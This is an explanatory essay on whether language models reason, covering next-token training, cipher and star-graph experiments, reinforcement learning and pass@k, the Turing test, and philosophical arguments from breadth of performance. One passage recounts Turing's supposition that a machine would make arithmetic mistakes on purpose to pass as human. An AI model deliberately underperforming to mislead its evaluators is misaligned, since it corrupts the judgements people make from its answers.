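This model would get a perfect score for logic on a test that contained only the first four items, although nothing in it responds to "if", "or" or "and". Chan and colleagues also refuse to call the last two conclusions fallacies, because they think only a system that aims at valid conclusions can commit one.

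They then tested 13 real base models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used 7,600 prompts like the one in the first row and 7,600 like the one in the fifth, varying the names and activities. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds with exactly the sentence the pattern gives. A few did so less often, notably a small model from Google's Gemma 3 family, which mostly followed the pattern after the valid premises but not after the invalid ones. Chan and colleagues read the outputs that did not match and found garbled versions of the same sentence, such as "Ann had dinner", and no sign that the models had avoided the fallacy.

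The experiment shows that most of these models readily draw the invalid conclusion. The researchers compared only the models' output and did not trace what happened inside, so the experiment doesn't show that the two circuits are responsible. The invalid prompts are also rather leading, because they end in "Therefore," when nothing new follows. Many people draw the same invalid conclusion in psychologists' experiments. The experiment had no items such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam did not make dinner. Therefore,", which would be a better test. The valid conclusion is that Ann did not have lunch, but the two circuits would produce "Ann had lunch", so a model that reliably got this right would need something more than those circuits.

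### What post-training changes

Chan and colleagues limit their conclusion to base models. In instruction tuning, good responses follow special markers that were probably absent from the model's earlier training data. The model still predicts the next token after instruction tuning, but the likely text after those markers is now a correct answer. Chan and colleagues therefore accept correctness as a fair measure of a post-trained model, and treat its failures as better evidence of a real limitation than a base model's failures. Much of the published evidence of models' logical mistakes comes from base models, so critics cannot assume that it also applies to post-trained models.

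One objection is that the boundary between earlier training and post-training is blurred, since developers now put worked problems into both, as the makers of Olmo 3 did. Chan and colleagues agree, but reply that developers deliberately exclude faulty reasoning only from the post-training examples.

The principle behind this view has an awkward consequence for reasoning models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers and ignoring the steps in the working, so correct answers became a direct goal of the training while valid steps remained a by-product.

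Shanahan thinks post-training makes much less difference. He imagines prompting a model with "Boris Frump is a", where Frump is a controversial politician. A base model might continue with high praise or a crude insult, while a model trained on human ratings might say "a well-known politician". Shanahan thinks the user is still asking which words are likely to come next, but now the raters must also approve of them. That is a reasonable description of training on human preferences, which is what he had in mind in 2022. It fits reinforcement learning on checkable answers less well, because there the reward depends on whether the answer is right rather than whether anyone likes it.

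### A language model as a Markov kernel

Højer puts the case in mathematical terms and applies it to reasoning models too. A Markov process is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. For a language model, the current state is all the text in its context window, the longest stretch of text it can take in at once. A Markov kernel is the rule that gives the probabilities of what comes next for every possible state:

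$$\kappa_\theta : X \to \Delta(V)$$

Here $X$ is the set of all texts that fit in the window, $V$ is the vocabulary, $\Delta(V)$ is the set of probability distributions over $V$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. For a text $x$, $\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the probability distribution over the next token.

Højer then asks what it would take for such a rule to behave logically, and gives two conditions. One is that changes that make no logical difference should make almost no difference to the output. Let $T$ be a set of such changes, for example swapping one person's name for another. For every change $t$ in $T$,

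$$d_{TV}\big(\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon_T$$

where $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between the two lists of probabilities. Say a model continues "Tom has 3 apples and buys 2, so he has" with "5" at a probability of 0.90, "6" at 0.05 and other words at 0.05. When Tom becomes Priya, and "he" becomes "she", the figures are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The distance is (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.20, which is a large effect for a name to have.

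The other condition concerns a rule of inference $r$, such as the one that leads from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". Whenever the rule leads from premises $x$ to a conclusion $y$, the model should almost always produce $y$:

$$\kappa_\theta(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta_r$$

If the model gives the conclusion a probability of at least 0.97 in every case, $\delta_r$ is 0.03. Højer points out that training does not enforce either condition. Training fits the model to the statistics of its training text, so any logical consistency comes from regularities in that text and is not guaranteed. He concludes that "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalising from data, is a better word than "reasoning" for what the models do.

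The second condition is too strict as it stands. From "If it rains, the match stops", "If it rains, the road floods" and "It rains", the same rule gives two conclusions. They can't both have a probability above one half, so even a perfect logician would fail the condition unless the question allowed only one answer.

A more serious problem is that the formalism doesn't rule out anything a computer with finite memory can do. Such a computer has a finite number of states, and its next state depends on its current one. A program that proves theorems and prints its proofs one token at a time is therefore a Markov kernel too, with probabilities of 0 and 1, and it could satisfy both conditions perfectly on the problems that fit in its memory. Calling the process "memoryless" doesn't exclude reasoning either, because the state includes whatever the model has written so far. After writing "8 × 12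 = 96", for example, the model can use the 96 in the next step.

In Marr's terms, the kernel describes only what the model computes, not the procedure it follows. Like Block's list of conversations, a full table of the kernel would be far too large to store, so a model must compute each row when it needs it, and the dispute is about how it does this. Højer partly accepts this point. He calls the kernel "implicit", notes that transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current models) compute it differently from a simple Markov model, and says that his measures would show only how stable the output is. He denies that models reason on the grounds that they minimise a loss that favours the most likely next token, which is the mismatch argument again.

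### Ciphers and probable answers

If next-token training shapes how models solve other problems, it should affect which problems they get wrong. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. Their reasoning starts from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

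Suppose a model is decoding a message and is slightly unsure of the letters. To use invented numbers, say the coded text has a probability of 0.6 if the original was the correct sentence and 0.1 if it was a particular wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 20 times as common in ordinary text, the model will rank it higher, by 2 (0.1 × 20) to 0.6. A system that was certain of the letters would replace the 0.1 with 0 and rule out the wrong sentence, however common it was.

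They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 11 tasks, including shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?". When the answer was an unlikely string, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", it decoded 13% correctly. Its mistakes were often fluent sentences, such as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." for a message about something not going as planned.

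They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. Explanations of ciphers often start with a shift of 1, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people use the shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with the rarer shift of 2. It sorted words correctly into alphabetical order 80% of the time, but into reverse alphabetical order, which is much rarer in web text, only 32% of the time. With numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82% and 80%.

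The results for different shifts are harder to reconcile with a general procedure than the effect of likely words. People also fall back on likely words when they listen to someone on a bad telephone line, and nobody takes this to show that they can't reason. But anyone who knows how to shift letters by 1 and by 3 can also shift them by 2, so a high score on the common shifts would have given a misleading idea of GPT-4's ability with ciphers. McCoy and colleagues ruled out poor spelling as an explanation by showing that GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a set of 1,000 words. However, they asked for answers without any working, and they claimed only that some problems are harder for the models, not impossible.

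A year later the team tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. o1 did far better than GPT-4, but it was still less accurate when the correct answer was unlikely. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. GPT-4 had scored 76% when it made acronyms from the first letters of words and 3% when it had to use the second letters, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. The researchers had to make the tasks harder to find any difference in accuracy, for instance by using lists in which every word began with "i". o1 also wrote much longer working for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks.

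McCoy and colleagues see these results as support for their approach, since OpenAI trained o1 to solve problems as well as, they assume, to predict text. But almost any mixture of improvement and remaining weakness would fit their approach, so the results aren't a very demanding test of it. The results do show that a weakness traceable to next-token training can shrink a lot with further training. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that prompts setting out a general strategy for the task also improved models' decoding, most of all on the uncommon shifts, which suggests that the models could do more than plain questions had shown. No one appears to have repeated the original experiments on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026.

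### A simple task that next-token training fails to teach

A popular argument against next-token prediction is that mistakes accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that this argument is about how a model writes out an answer, not what it has learned. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step has learned the task rather well, and a program could make good use of it by checking the model's steps and going back after errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan instead looked for a task that next-token training fails to teach at all.

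They used a star-shaped graph, with several paths leading out from a central node. The model gets a shuffled list of connections, a start and a goal, and must write out the path from start to goal. Suppose the connections are 80→23, 4→9, 17→62, 4→80, 9→51 and 4→17, the start is 4 and the goal is 23. The correct path is 4, 80, 23. To choose 80 over 9 and 17, the model has to work backwards from the goal.

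During training, the model predicts each node with the correct earlier nodes in its input. Once it has 80, it can find 23 by looking for the connection that starts with 80. On a longer path, it can find every node after the first choice this way, without planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Only the first choice requires the model to find the route, and that single token gives it too little to learn from.

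The models fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path about as often as they would have by guessing, which is about 20% of the time with five paths. The same happened with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and with Mamba, a network with a different design. The models did learn to solve the task when the researchers trained them to write the path backwards from the goal, so they could carry out the procedure, but ordinary training had not led them to it. Hiding the earlier nodes during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, though in most cases the models could no longer fit the training examples.

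This is good evidence that next-token training can produce a system that fits its training data without learning the task, but not that the training target is the wrong one. On new graphs, a model that guesses among five paths has an average loss of log 5, or about 1.61, on the first choice, while a model that plans has a loss of almost 0. Better prediction would have required planning, but training didn't produce a model that plans.

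*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if some test can tell a model's next $k$ tokens from real text, then the model's next-token loss can be lowered. Lowering the loss therefore also pushes the model towards longer coherent passages. But the proof does not show that training will find the improvement, and on the star graphs it didn't.

The models in that experiment were small and had to give the path straight away. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their result is compatible with earlier proofs that next-token training can teach multi-step tasks when the training text spells out the steps. A model that could first write the path backwards, then write it out forwards as its answer, would avoid the difficulty.

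### Context-directed extrapolation

Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, and the phrase has become shorthand for the view that models only repeat likely sequences of words. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, reject both this description and the claim that models have advanced reasoning like people's. They propose that models solve problems by "context-directed extrapolation". In their account, a model learns many expectations, or priors, from its training data, and the prompt determines which of them it extends to the problem.

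Bonial and colleagues argue against the parrot view with the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". The base version of Meta's Llama 3 continues it with 12, following the examples in adding 1 to the sum, even though 11 follows "8 + 3 =" in most text. Models can also interpret an invented idiom, "winking at pringles", after reading a single definition. As evidence against advanced reasoning, Bonial and colleagues cite experiments in which models complete patterns of random tokens less well when those tokens are rare in the training data. A general procedure for copying a pattern should not depend on how common the tokens are.

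They describe the limit using a well-known classification of educational objectives. In their view, models can remember and understand, but cannot apply what they have learned to a new problem unless someone supplies the relevant generalisation. Subbarao Kambhampati's description of the models as doing "approximate retrieval" is related.

This account seems to describe base models better than either extreme, but it is hard to test. Bonial and colleagues say it would be incomplete if a model kept succeeding when the test had ruled out help from training priors, but it is hard to see how anyone could be sure of ruling that out for a model trained on trillions of words. One of their predictions also seems backwards. They expect rewordings that preserve a task's meaning to change results more than edits that disrupt the cue for the right prior, although on their own account the cue should matter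 most. Some of their evidence is also old. On a test of spotting social blunders, they compare a score of 0.82 for children aged 9 to 11 with 0.4 for the best models, which were versions of Flan-T5, a small Google model from 2022. They also exclude systems that use tools, including many that people now use.

### What training rewards and what a model learns

The main reply to all these arguments is that a training task doesn't determine the mechanism a system develops to perform it. Natural selection favours reproduction and doesn't directly reward valid argument, yet it produced brains that can do logic. McCoy and colleagues themselves use examples from biology, which show that a simple pressure can produce an impressive ability and that the original purpose can leave weaknesses behind. Clark's nutcrackers, which survive by finding thousands of seeds they buried months earlier, have better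 spatial memory than related birds that store fewer. People suffer from back pain partly because their spines evolved for walking on four legs.

A more specific reply is that predicting the solution to a problem may require solving it. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel whose last page names the culprit. To predict the name well, a model would have to follow the plot. In a simpler example, the text reads "351 × 373 =" and a model can predict only that the answer has six digits. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 900,000 six-digit numbers, its loss on the answer is about 13.7, while a model that works out 130,923 has a loss of almost 0. Next-token training therefore rewards calculation, even though its formula has no term for truth. Worked solutions make the calculation easier, because each step is a small calculation from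 the text before it.

This reply refutes the claim that a next-token predictor *cannot* reason, but it doesn't show that any particular model does. It shows that the right mechanism would lower the loss, not that training will produce that mechanism. Memorising the answer would lower the loss on that text just as well, and the star graphs show that training sometimes produces a cheat instead. Showing that a particular model reasons requires evidence about that model, such as the circuits for arithmetic that researchers have found inside some models.

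Shanahan calls this reply "tempting", but he is more cautious about it than some of the people who quote him. He grants that training might produce mechanisms that deserve a higher-level description. He denies that these mechanisms could amount to belief, because a bare language model can't check what it says against anything outside its text. He thinks reasoning is a harder case, because logic doesn't depend on subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever the words mean. He also accepts that next-token prediction can sometimes solve reasoning problems that were not in the training data.

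Shanahan thinks we lack a reason to trust the result. We can trust a theorem prover because the steps of its computation mirror the steps of a valid argument. To trust a bare language model in the same way, he says, we would have to reverse-engineer it and find a mechanism that works the same way. The dispute is therefore about what is inside the model, and knowing the training task isn't enough to settle it.

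Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that models are more than next-token predictors because developers go on to train them to answer questions and give advice. They compare models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy when its makers changed it to suit children. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues say it remains a product for displacing water because its makers never redesigned it as a lubricant. By the same test, a base model that solves logic problems is more like WD-40, which is close to what Chan and colleagues say about such a model.

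Their other argument also applies to base models. A system trained on baseball and one trained on baking both predict tokens, so this fact can't explain why only the first can name good pitchers from the 1970s. An explanation has to describe what each system has learned about how words and sentences are related. They compare the "just next token" view with the idea that evolution is only about genes, which leaves out how genes work together in an organism. This is a good argument that "it predicts the next token" is an incomplete explanation of a model's behaviour, but it leaves open whether the complete explanation would include reasoning.

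People also rarely use a model on its own. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that models are next-token predictors but recommends describing the whole deployed system, including any tools. It cites GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. A benchmark score for such a system measures the model and its tools together.

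### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If a base model's correct answers are by-products, it matters a lot how reinforcement learning on checkable answers affects them. This training might teach the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only increase how often the model gives solutions it already gave occasionally. Researchers call the second effect "sharpening".

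Much of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems, and reinforcement learning makes the model much better at one and hopeless at the other.

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
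|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is far ahead with one attempt, but the base model is far ahead with 256. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of reversal on real benchmarks of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up and often overtook them with many. The base models also already gave a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods of reinforcement learning mostly make such solutions more likely, and narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

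Pass@k rewards lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random has about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and about a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base models' solutions to some of the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for most of them. Wen and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). They had another language model check the working and counted an attempt only if both the working and the answer were right. By that count, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems even with many attempts.

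Researchers at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the starting model had failed at every attempt. The starting model had already learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, so the result shows that long training can add abilities to such a model, but is weaker evidence about what it adds to a base model.

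The training method helps explain why the results differ. If all 16 attempts in one of DeepSeek's groups are wrong, no attempt stands out, so the model learns nothing about how to solve that question. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has about a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of 16, which is enough to learn from, while one that succeeds once in a million attempts almost never gets one. Reinforcement learning must therefore start with problems the model can already solve occasionally. But success on easier problems can help the model solve harder ones, which training can then reward too.

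A controlled experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue fits this explanation. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), they trained models on artificial problems so that they would know exactly what the earlier training had contained. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when the earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were just beyond what the model could already do reliably. On problems that were too easy, it only made the model more likely to produce correct answers it could already find.

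Bonial and colleagues (2026) are sceptical of post-training in general. They cite a finding that the results of base and instruction-tuned models correlate after accounting for which tasks the tuning covered, and infer that tuning doesn't change a model's abilities much. They also rightly say that success on a task resembling the training tasks is weak evidence of general reasoning. But they count whatever a model learns in post-training as another prior, so even a new ability produced by reinforcement learning would fit their account. Chan and colleagues raise the separate concern that better scores after post-training may partly reflect better instruction-following.

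The distinction between adding an ability and sharpening one is also less clear than the debate suggests. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so a base model would eventually write any proof if it had enough attempts. Training can greatly reduce the number of attempts it needs. A model that gets each step right half the time solves a ten-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it solves the problem about 90% of the time, even though it could already do each step before training. Reasoning as performance requires reliability, so in that sense the trained model has gained an ability.

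## The view that broad performance is evidence enough

A model that solves ten-step problems 90% of the time has an ability, whatever its developers trained it to do. Some philosophers and AI researchers go further and think that when a system does well on enough different kinds of tasks, people should conclude that it reasons, as they do about one another, without first needing a theory of how it works. The strength of this argument depends mostly on how likely it is that a system that doesn't reason would have done just as well.

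### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to be worth discussing, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

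Turing treated success in the imitation game as enough to show that a machine can think, but he didn't treat failure as proof that it can't. A machine might lose because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Turing called this a strong objection, but one that nobody needs to worry about if a machine wins.

The game can cover almost any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The sample answer to the sum, 105,621, is wrong by 100. Turing also expected a machine to make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. Such answers would count as errors on a benchmark, so passing for a person is different from reasoning well. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, mentions a test there in March 2025 in which judges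 took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the actual humans as human. The judges must have been responding to something GPT-4.5 displayed more than people do, and it need not have been reasoning.

Turing's reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson is more useful here. Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet from thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that examiners already use a version of his game, the oral exam, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". His imagined examiner asks a sonnet's author questions that a recording of someone reading the sonnet could not answer. The first is whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line. The author says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which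 would scan, but the author replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the author explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

The oral exam is another counterexample to Konigsberg's claim that questions and answers can't reveal the process behind them. The examiner has only questions and answers to go on, and she uses them to find out whether the candidate learnt the material by heart. Turing didn't estimate how often a candidate who was very good at repeating memorised material would pass.

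### From varied success to reasoning

*Going Whole Hog*, by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025), is the most ambitious recent defence of this view. Their "Whole Hog Thesis" is that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that knows things, makes plans and reasons. They start from what they think anyone can observe, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it correctly. They then argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it. They also argue that answering is an action, that actions require intentions, and that intentions require goals. On their view, anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to fit the questions, can reason. They treat each of these steps as a reasonable inference that strong contrary evidence could overturn, not as true by definition.

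Philosophers call this kind of argument inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. Cappelen and Dever imagine a man called Adam who agrees that Claude has told him the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows it. They say Adam leaves the answer unexplained and has no reason to expect Claude to get the next question right. If Claude knows some geography, that explains both this answer and further correct ones.

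Adam could reply that Claude has a stored list of capitals. That explains the answer and predicts more correct answers about capitals, but it doesn't predict correct answers about which of two rivers is longer, or a sensible plan for a weekend in Madrid. Adam has to add another list for each new type of question, while the hypothesis that Claude can work things out needs no additions. This is why defenders of the view put so much weight on breadth.

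Breadth is also central to Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature* by a philosopher, two specialists in machine learning and language, and a researcher on data and policy. According to Johnson, they look for ability across many fields, including mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and for strong performance within each. Instead of a single decisive test, they use three tiers of evidence:

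| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Turing-test level | basic literacy, adequate conversation |
| Expert | gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields |
| Superhuman | revolutionary scientific discoveries |

They think the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third because hardly any people reach it. They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current models do too. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence", and says their question is more troubling than their answer. That objection matters less for reasoning, since the range of results is the same whatever people call it. One of the four, Leon Bergen, concedes that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems, so he accepts the premise of the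 critics who demand a theory but not their conclusion.

### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a pass should move anyone's opinion. Let $P(R)$ be the probability, before the test, that a system reasons. Let $p_R$ be the chance that it passes if it reasons, and $p_S$ the chance that it passes if it relies on a shortcut. To keep things simple, assume it does one or the other. Then

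$$P(R \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(R)\, p_R}{P(R)\, p_R + (1 - P(R))\, p_S}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability that a system reasons, $P(R)$, is 0.2 before the test, and that a system that reasons passes 90% of the time while one that uses a shortcut passes 60% of the time. A pass raises the probability of reasoning only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 0.27, so the test provides little evidence. If the testers redesign the test so that the shortcut passes only 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 0.82.

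| Test (invented numbers) | $p_R$ | $p_S$ | Probability of reasoning after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Original, if reasoners never slip | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Redesigned | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Redesigned, if reasoners often slip | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

Changing $p_R$ has little effect on the probability, which would stay below 0.3 after a pass even if reasoners always passed the original test. Changing $p_S$ has a very large effect, and the two sides disagree about its value. Both can accept that a model got the score, and they expect a system that reasons to do well.

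The final probability also depends on the starting one. Someone who began at 0.02 instead of 0.2 would reach only about 0.27 after the redesigned test, but could still agree that a pass multiplies the odds by 18 (0.90 / 0.05). The disagreement about what a score shows is therefore about $p_S$, and people who settle it may still end up with different opinions.

Breadth helps because several weak tests can together provide strong evidence. Suppose a system passes ten tests, each as weak as the original one, and the results are independent. A system that reasons would pass all ten about 35% of the time and one that uses shortcuts would do so about 0.6% of the time, so the probability of reasoning rises to 0.94. Konigsberg himself points out that a chess program took only chess tests, whereas a language model can take tests in law, medicine and mathematics. Success in all of them can be much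 better evidence than success in one, so he can't be quite right that, with the arrival of language models, researchers expanded their claims about intelligence without expanding the evidence.

However, the calculation makes a strong assumption of independence. If one shortcut works on every test, a system that passes one test with it will pass them all, so ten passes are no stronger evidence than one and the probability stays at 0.27. For example, a system that had stored the answers to every published exam would pass exams in fifty subjects. Passing a single unpublished exam would be better evidence against that explanation than passing all fifty. Testing many subjects rules out narrow shortcuts, but ruling out a broad one also requires new questions.

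In Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says that language models do "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his account, a model has absorbed a vast number of written solutions and assembles something that resembles them. Kambhampati thinks this explains the models' steady progress in mathematics and programming. A program can check the results in those fields, so developers can reward a model for producing the right kind of steps even if it never learns a general procedure. If he is right, $p_S$ could be high across many subjects at once.

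Bonial and colleagues want testers to rule out both memory and context-directed extrapolation, which means requiring a $p_S$ close to zero. That is stricter than necessary, since the redesigned test above is useful even though a model using the shortcut sometimes passes it.

People have misjudged $p_S$ before. According to Quanta Magazine, it was hard to imagine in the 1990s how brute-force search could defeat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. Anyone who had thought that only a humanlike understanding of chess could beat Kasparov would have wrongly concluded from the victory that Deep Blue had one.

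### How good people are at spotting minds

Cappelen and Dever argue that the mere possibility of a mindless ChatGPT doesn't weaken the evidence that it has a mind. This is their reply to philosophers' stories about mindless systems that behave intelligently, such as Block's lookup machine. They treat behaviour as evidence of a mind and don't claim that the right behaviour amounts to having one. They compare this to seeing Jones standing over a corpse with a knife. We conclude that he is the murderer, even though he *could* be innocent.

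Defenders of this view are right that a bare possibility is not an objection. Nobody could build Block's machine, so we need not worry that ChatGPT might be one. But the strength of the evidence against Jones depends on how often innocent people stand over corpses with knives. This almost never happens in most places, but it happens every day in a hospital mortuary, where the knife would be no evidence of murder. Critics who propose a specific shortcut that could have produced a model's answers are claiming that the test is like the mortuary, because a model that doesn't reason could easily give the same answers.

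Cappelen and Dever think otherwise, mainly because they think people are extremely good at detecting minds, with a reliability well over 99%. We don't think that the pavement has beliefs, or that our friends have none. They argue that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that produced canned replies according to simple rules, fooled people only briefly. In one transcript, a company vice-president who doesn't know that he is talking to ELIZA says "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences. By contrast, many people have talked to current models at great length and still judge that the models understand.

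The 99% figure comes mostly from easy cases. People, dogs and refrigerators differ in almost every way, so success at sorting them says little about $p_S$, the chance that people would credit a fluent system with reasoning when it doesn't reason. Before language models, there were hardly any such systems to misjudge. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) also endorses the view that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions. Cappelen and Dever anticipate part of this objection. They consider whether we might be detecting people and inferring minds from that, and reply that we readily attribute mental states to fictional creatures with very different bodies. This shows that people are willing to attribute minds to strange things, but not that they would be right to do so.

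### Clever Hans and Clever Mathematician

Cappelen and Dever say that even if Kambhampati is right that language models work by approximate retrieval, the models could still be planning or reasoning, because a low-level process can be a way of doing a high-level one. They agree that Clever Hans, the horse that took cues from his trainer, couldn't add. Then they imagine Clever Mathematician, who makes a few marks on the blackboard, watches the audience's reactions, and continues wherever people's eyes light up. In this way he proves lemmas and uses them to prove theorems. They think that at some point he simply is a mathematician, and that approximately recalling other people's plans can likewise be a way of planning.

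Cappelen and Dever don't extend this to every system. ELIZA's tricks, like Hans's, worked only in a narrow range and responded crudely to feedback. Language models can produce almost any text and respond to fine details of the prompt. At that level of flexibility, Cappelen and Dever think, "the simulation has become the reality".

The example has a problem, because Clever Mathematician depends on an audience that can recognise a promising step. He would fail if he worked alone, which means that much of the mathematical skill belongs to the audience. A psychologist exposed Hans in much the same way, by having people ask him questions they didn't know the answers to. The equivalent test for a language model would be a problem for which its training text offers no useful guide.

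Even so, a model that retrieves may also be reasoning, just as a person whose thinking can be explained in terms of neurons may still be reasoning. If a model retrieves an intermediate step that both supports and causes its conclusion, it meets the definition of reasoning as process. Some of the disagreement is therefore about which processes count as reasoning. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the dispute over human-like abilities and shallow pattern matching to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which test scores cannot settle.

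### The comparison with people

People credit one another with reasoning without having a theory of the brain, and the argument from parity is that models should face no stricter standard. Cappelen and Dever point out that humans are "opaque black boxes" too. Turing thought that anyone who rejected behaviour as evidence would end up doubting every mind except their own. In his view, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing about it.

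Cappelen and Dever propose that anyone who objects that a model can't have some mental ability should first check whether the objection would also apply to ordinary people. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues apply the same test to the objections that models make things up and that they have no body. They reply that people have false memories, and that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, yet nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

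Konigsberg replies that with people we have much more evidence than behaviour. When someone says she is in pain, we also know that she has a nervous system that carries pain signals, that she learned what the word means as a child by feeling pain, and that she belongs to a species in which pain helps survival. Each of these facts independently supports what she says. He argues that none of them holds for a machine, so its behaviour is the only evidence. Mancoridis and colleagues think exams work for people because we also know how people typically misunderstand things.

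Defenders of this view reply that shared biology can't be a requirement. Chen and colleagues hold that the human brain is only one possible design for an intelligent system. Cappelen and Dever add that a system with a different history may make its own pattern of mistakes. People who look at the inside of a mask see a normal, outward-facing face, because their vision developed in a world where objects usually bulge outwards. The illusion helps explain how vision works, and nobody takes it as proof that people can't see. Psychologists also learned how people think from the systematic errors of judgement that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented. Cappelen and Dever suggest that studies of models' failures could likewise start a science of how models think.

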